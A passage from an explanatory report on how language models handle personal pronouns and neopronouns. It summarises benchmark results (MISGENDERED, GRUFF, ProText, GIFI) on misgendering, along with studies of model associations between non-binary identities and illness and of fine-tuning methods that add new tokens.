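| One symbol for all pronouns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pronouns supplied after training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary model learns to link "John" with "he". A category for "other" pronouns can include any new pronoun, but it creates a single third group, which respondents to Dev and colleagues' survey had objected to.

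Replacing every pronoun with one symbol prevents a model from treating "xe" differently from "he". Lauscher and colleagues tried this on a coreference system. Its average score fell from 80.6 on ordinary text to 59.4 when they replaced the pronouns only in the test data, which shows how heavily it relied on familiar words. Retraining it on text with the same replacement raised the score to 76.4. They also replaced "I" and "you", so replacing only third-person pronouns might lower the score less.

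Like neutral rewriting, the symbol can make it harder to tell two people apart. It also can't help a chatbot, which has to write an actual pronoun. Supplying pronouns after training is more promising for chatbots. The software could start with "they" and switch once someone states another pronoun, much as the transgender communities Zimman studied recommend. Lauscher and colleagues proposed this design but didn't test it.

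### Using a stated pronoun

MISGENDERED was an early test of whether models could use a person's stated pronouns. Each item gives the person's pronouns, then a sentence with a blank, such as "Could you lend it to ___?" If Aamari goes by "xe", the answer is "xem". Hossain and colleagues tested models with up to about seven billion parameters on eleven sets of pronouns. The models were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Giving some models up to 20 worked examples raised the best neopronoun result to 64.7%.

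Newer models do far better. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ran an updated version of the test on five models in July 2025. The table shows their accuracy when the prompt included no worked examples.

| Model | he (%) | they (%) | Best neopronoun (%) | Worst neopronoun (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 (ey) | 95.3 (vi) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 99.1 | 100 (xe) | 92.9 (vi) |
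| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 94.2 | 85.4 (ey) | 64.9 (e) |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 64.4 | 73.5 (ae) | 49.1 (thon) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 70.0 (thon) | 1.2 (vi) |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet handled every neopronoun about as well as "he". DeepSeek-V3 failed on "he" too, so its results probably reflect trouble with the task itself. With worked examples, it reached 77.9% on "he", 99.7% on "they" and 85.8% on "vi".

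Some grammatical forms are harder for the models than others. Across all the pronoun sets, Qwen2.5 was right 98.7% of the time on subject forms such as "xe", but only 57.2% on reflexives such as "xemself". GPT-4o was right 99.5% of the time on subject forms and 90.4% on reflexives. A test that used only subject forms would have given both models higher scores.

Filling a gap is easier than writing freely, since the right word is usually in the sentence just before. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, had 22 models continue a text that used a particular pronoun, then measured what share of the pronouns in the continuation came from the same set. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest average, 75%, followed by GPT-4o with 73%. The measure is somewhat harsh, because introducing another character with a different pronoun lowers a model's score. Avoiding pronouns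 can also lower the score, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did this in almost half of its continuations.

Whether a model is found to misgender someone can depend on the test. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) converted three datasets to measure misgendering both from a model's probabilities and from the text it generated. The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items. People who reviewed 2,400 of the generated texts also found misgendering that went well beyond pronouns and that the automatic tests couldn't detect.

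### What an average can hide

A model that is always right for ten sets of pronouns and always wrong for "vi" averages 91% over the eleven sets, a high score even though it misgenders everyone who goes by "vi". The problem is worse if the average is weighted by how many people use each set. If two people in a thousand go by "vi", the same model scores 99.8% while misgendering both of them every time.

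Shan and colleagues try to penalise uneven results with the score

GDR = 1 / (1 + σ/μ),

where μ is the average accuracy over the pronoun sets and σ is the standard deviation. The model in the example would score about 0.76 instead of 0.91. But a model that is right only 20% of the time on every set has a σ of zero and gets a perfect 1. Neither number can replace a list of the results for each pronoun.

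Average accuracy can hide large differences between pronouns, as results for German show. *GRUFF* introduces someone with a pronoun, adds up to five sentences about another person with a different pronoun, then returns to the first person and leaves a gap. A model has to fill the gap with "er" (he), "sie" (she) or one of the neopronouns "xier" and "en". Across seven models, accuracy was 66.5% for "er", 63.2% for "sie", 66.7% for "xier" and 23.5% for "en". The average of 55% isn't close to any of the four, and a test with "xier" as its only neopronoun would have suggested that the models treated neopronouns no worse than "er".

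Rarity alone can't easily explain why "en" did so much worse than "xier". The researchers suspect that the spelling of "en" is the problem, because "-en" ends most German infinitives and "ent-" begins many verbs, while "xier" doesn't resemble other German words. They ruled out the accompanying noun forms as the cause by swapping them between the pronouns, after which "en" still scored 23.3%.

In most of their mistakes, the models repeated the other person's pronoun. Three German speakers made no mistakes on a sample of 600 items, so the texts weren't confusing to people. *GRUFF* didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but it cites a 2026 paper by Vagrant Gautam in which such models did barely better than chance on the English version of this task. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet got their high scores on items about one person, so those scores don't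 show that a model can keep track of two people's pronouns in a news report.

### Rewriting longer texts

People often ask models to summarise or restyle text about someone, which gives models many chances to change that person's pronouns. *ProText*, published in 2026, tests this with 640 English texts, averaging 66 words each, by 100 writers. Each text is about a person identified by name, job, title or family relationship, and the writer uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. In April 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text once as journalism and once as humour.

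The models rarely misgendered people referred to as "he" or "she", with error rates below 5%. When the text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered pronoun, usually following stereotypes about the job or title. In one text, Mrs. Thompson has the plans ready and "they've" been on top of everything. GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" in its own sentences but kept "they've" inside a quotation. Gemini sometimes read singular "they" as plural, and described several bad journalists when the text was about one.

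Mrs. Thompson's text doesn't include her preferred pronoun. A human editor might also read "they" as a casual way to refer to someone and treat "Mrs." as better evidence of her pronoun. Adding a statement of her pronouns would show whether the model had ignored her choice or only misread the text.

Gemini also changed "he" to "they" for a male florist and a male hairdresser. The researchers saw such changes only when the man's job was neutral or associated with women. Avoiding "he" only for some men singles them out, just as the airport officer singled out one passenger by saying only "Thank you". *ProText* permits any change to a neutral pronoun, so its scores don't reflect this kind of degendering.

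In the paper's user study, eight LGBTQ+ people who often used neopronouns read the texts and agreed that researchers could add neopronouns by replacing "they". The researchers didn't test how models treat neopronouns, because the models were already struggling with "they".

### Guessing a pronoun or a gender

Shan and colleagues gave language models openings such as "My friend is a doctor" and found that none ever used a neopronoun in the continuation. Their index counts this as unfair, because it gives the highest score to a model that uses "he", "she" and each neopronoun equally often. But when no one has stated a person's pronoun, "xe" is as much a guess as "he", and a model that called one friend in ten "xe" would misgender nearly all of the friends it described that way. The low use of "they" is a better reason for concern. "They" would have avoided a guess, but it rarely made up more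 than 10% of the pronouns in sentences about jobs.

Tang and colleagues also tested the reverse, asking models to infer a person's gender from a sentence with a name and a pronoun. For "Xe cried loudly and often", the expected answer is "non-binary" even if the person is called Alex. GPT-4o gave the expected answer 99.2% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet did so only 41.7% of the time when a woman's name appeared with "he".

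Hossain and colleagues warn that pronouns don't reveal someone's gender, since a non-binary person may go by "he" and someone who goes by "xe" may not be non-binary. Some of the answers that Tang and colleagues marked wrong may therefore have been reasonable. A model can write about Alex without information about Alex's gender, as long as it has the right pronoun.

### Associations with non-binary people

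A model could use everyone's pronouns correctly and still associate non-binary people with illness. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* tested 16 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families for such associations. It uses Judith Butler's idea that language makes some genders easy to imagine and others almost unimaginable, partly by tying "man" and "woman" to biological sex.

The researchers first measured how probable various words were after openings such as "The person who has testosterone is". No model ever ranked a word such as "nonbinary" or "transgender" above both "a man" and "a woman". For comparison, the researchers tested 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen". The largest T5 model gave all five of the transgender and non-binary terms a lower probability than a typical random noun, even though "The person who has testosterone is windscreen" makes no sense. Tokenization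 may have contributed, because the researchers scored each word by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces, which lowers the scores of words split into many pieces.

Larger models tied gender to sex more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between model size and the strength of the link. One would expect this, since larger models predict ordinary text more accurately and most writing about people with prostates is about men. Developers therefore can't count on larger models to weaken the link.

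To test associations with illness, the researchers compared the probability of 110 illnesses after a gender term with their probability after "a man":

log p(illness | The person who is nonbinary has) − log p(illness | The person who is a man has).

The scores for transgender and non-binary terms were generally higher for mental illnesses than for physical ones. The models may have learned this from text about the distress that discrimination causes, but it could still do harm in medicine if a system rates mental illness as more likely for a non-binary patient and misses a physical illness. The audit measured probabilities in single sentences, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a clinic.

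### New tokens and new training text

Ovalle and colleagues tested a way to keep neopronouns from being split into several tokens. They gave each form of "xe" its own token, then fine-tuned Pythia models on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced some of the pronouns with forms of "xe". They updated the whole model in some versions and only the word embeddings in others. The table shows how often the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, chose the stated pronoun after fine-tuning on biographies with 10% of the pronouns replaced.

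| Tokens for "xe" | What training changed | he (%) | she (%) | xe (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Nothing | 96.8 | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary | Whole model | 89.6 | 86.1 | 14.5 |
| New | Whole model | 94.8 | 83.5 | 37.8 |
| Ordinary | Embeddings only | 86.5 | 72.9 | 16.8 |
| New | Embeddings only | 85.0 | 72.2 | 53.6 |

Adding text alone helped, but adding new tokens as well helped much more. The best result for "xe" in any version was 58.4%. The main drawback was that results for "he" fell by almost 12 points in the version that did best in the table. Ovalle and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because it helps the worst-served group, though they write that the people affected should have a say. Updating the whole model with new tokens lowered results for "he" by only two points, so a developer could also accept a smaller gain to limit the loss for "he".

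These models remained poor at grammar. The version that scored 53.6% chose the wrong form of "xe" about 60% of the time. The largest model in the study had only 1.4 billion parameters. GPT-4o's later scores suggest that a much larger model can learn neopronouns even when its tokenizer splits them, so new tokens may matter most for small models.

Like the gender-neutral rewriters, this method changed the pronouns of real people. Using text by and about people who go by "xe" would avoid this, but little such text exists. Giving "xe" its own tokens doesn't help a model handle pronouns that people coin later. A chatbot that lets people state their pronouns could accept a new one immediately, but only tests on newly invented pronouns would show whether it used every form correctly.
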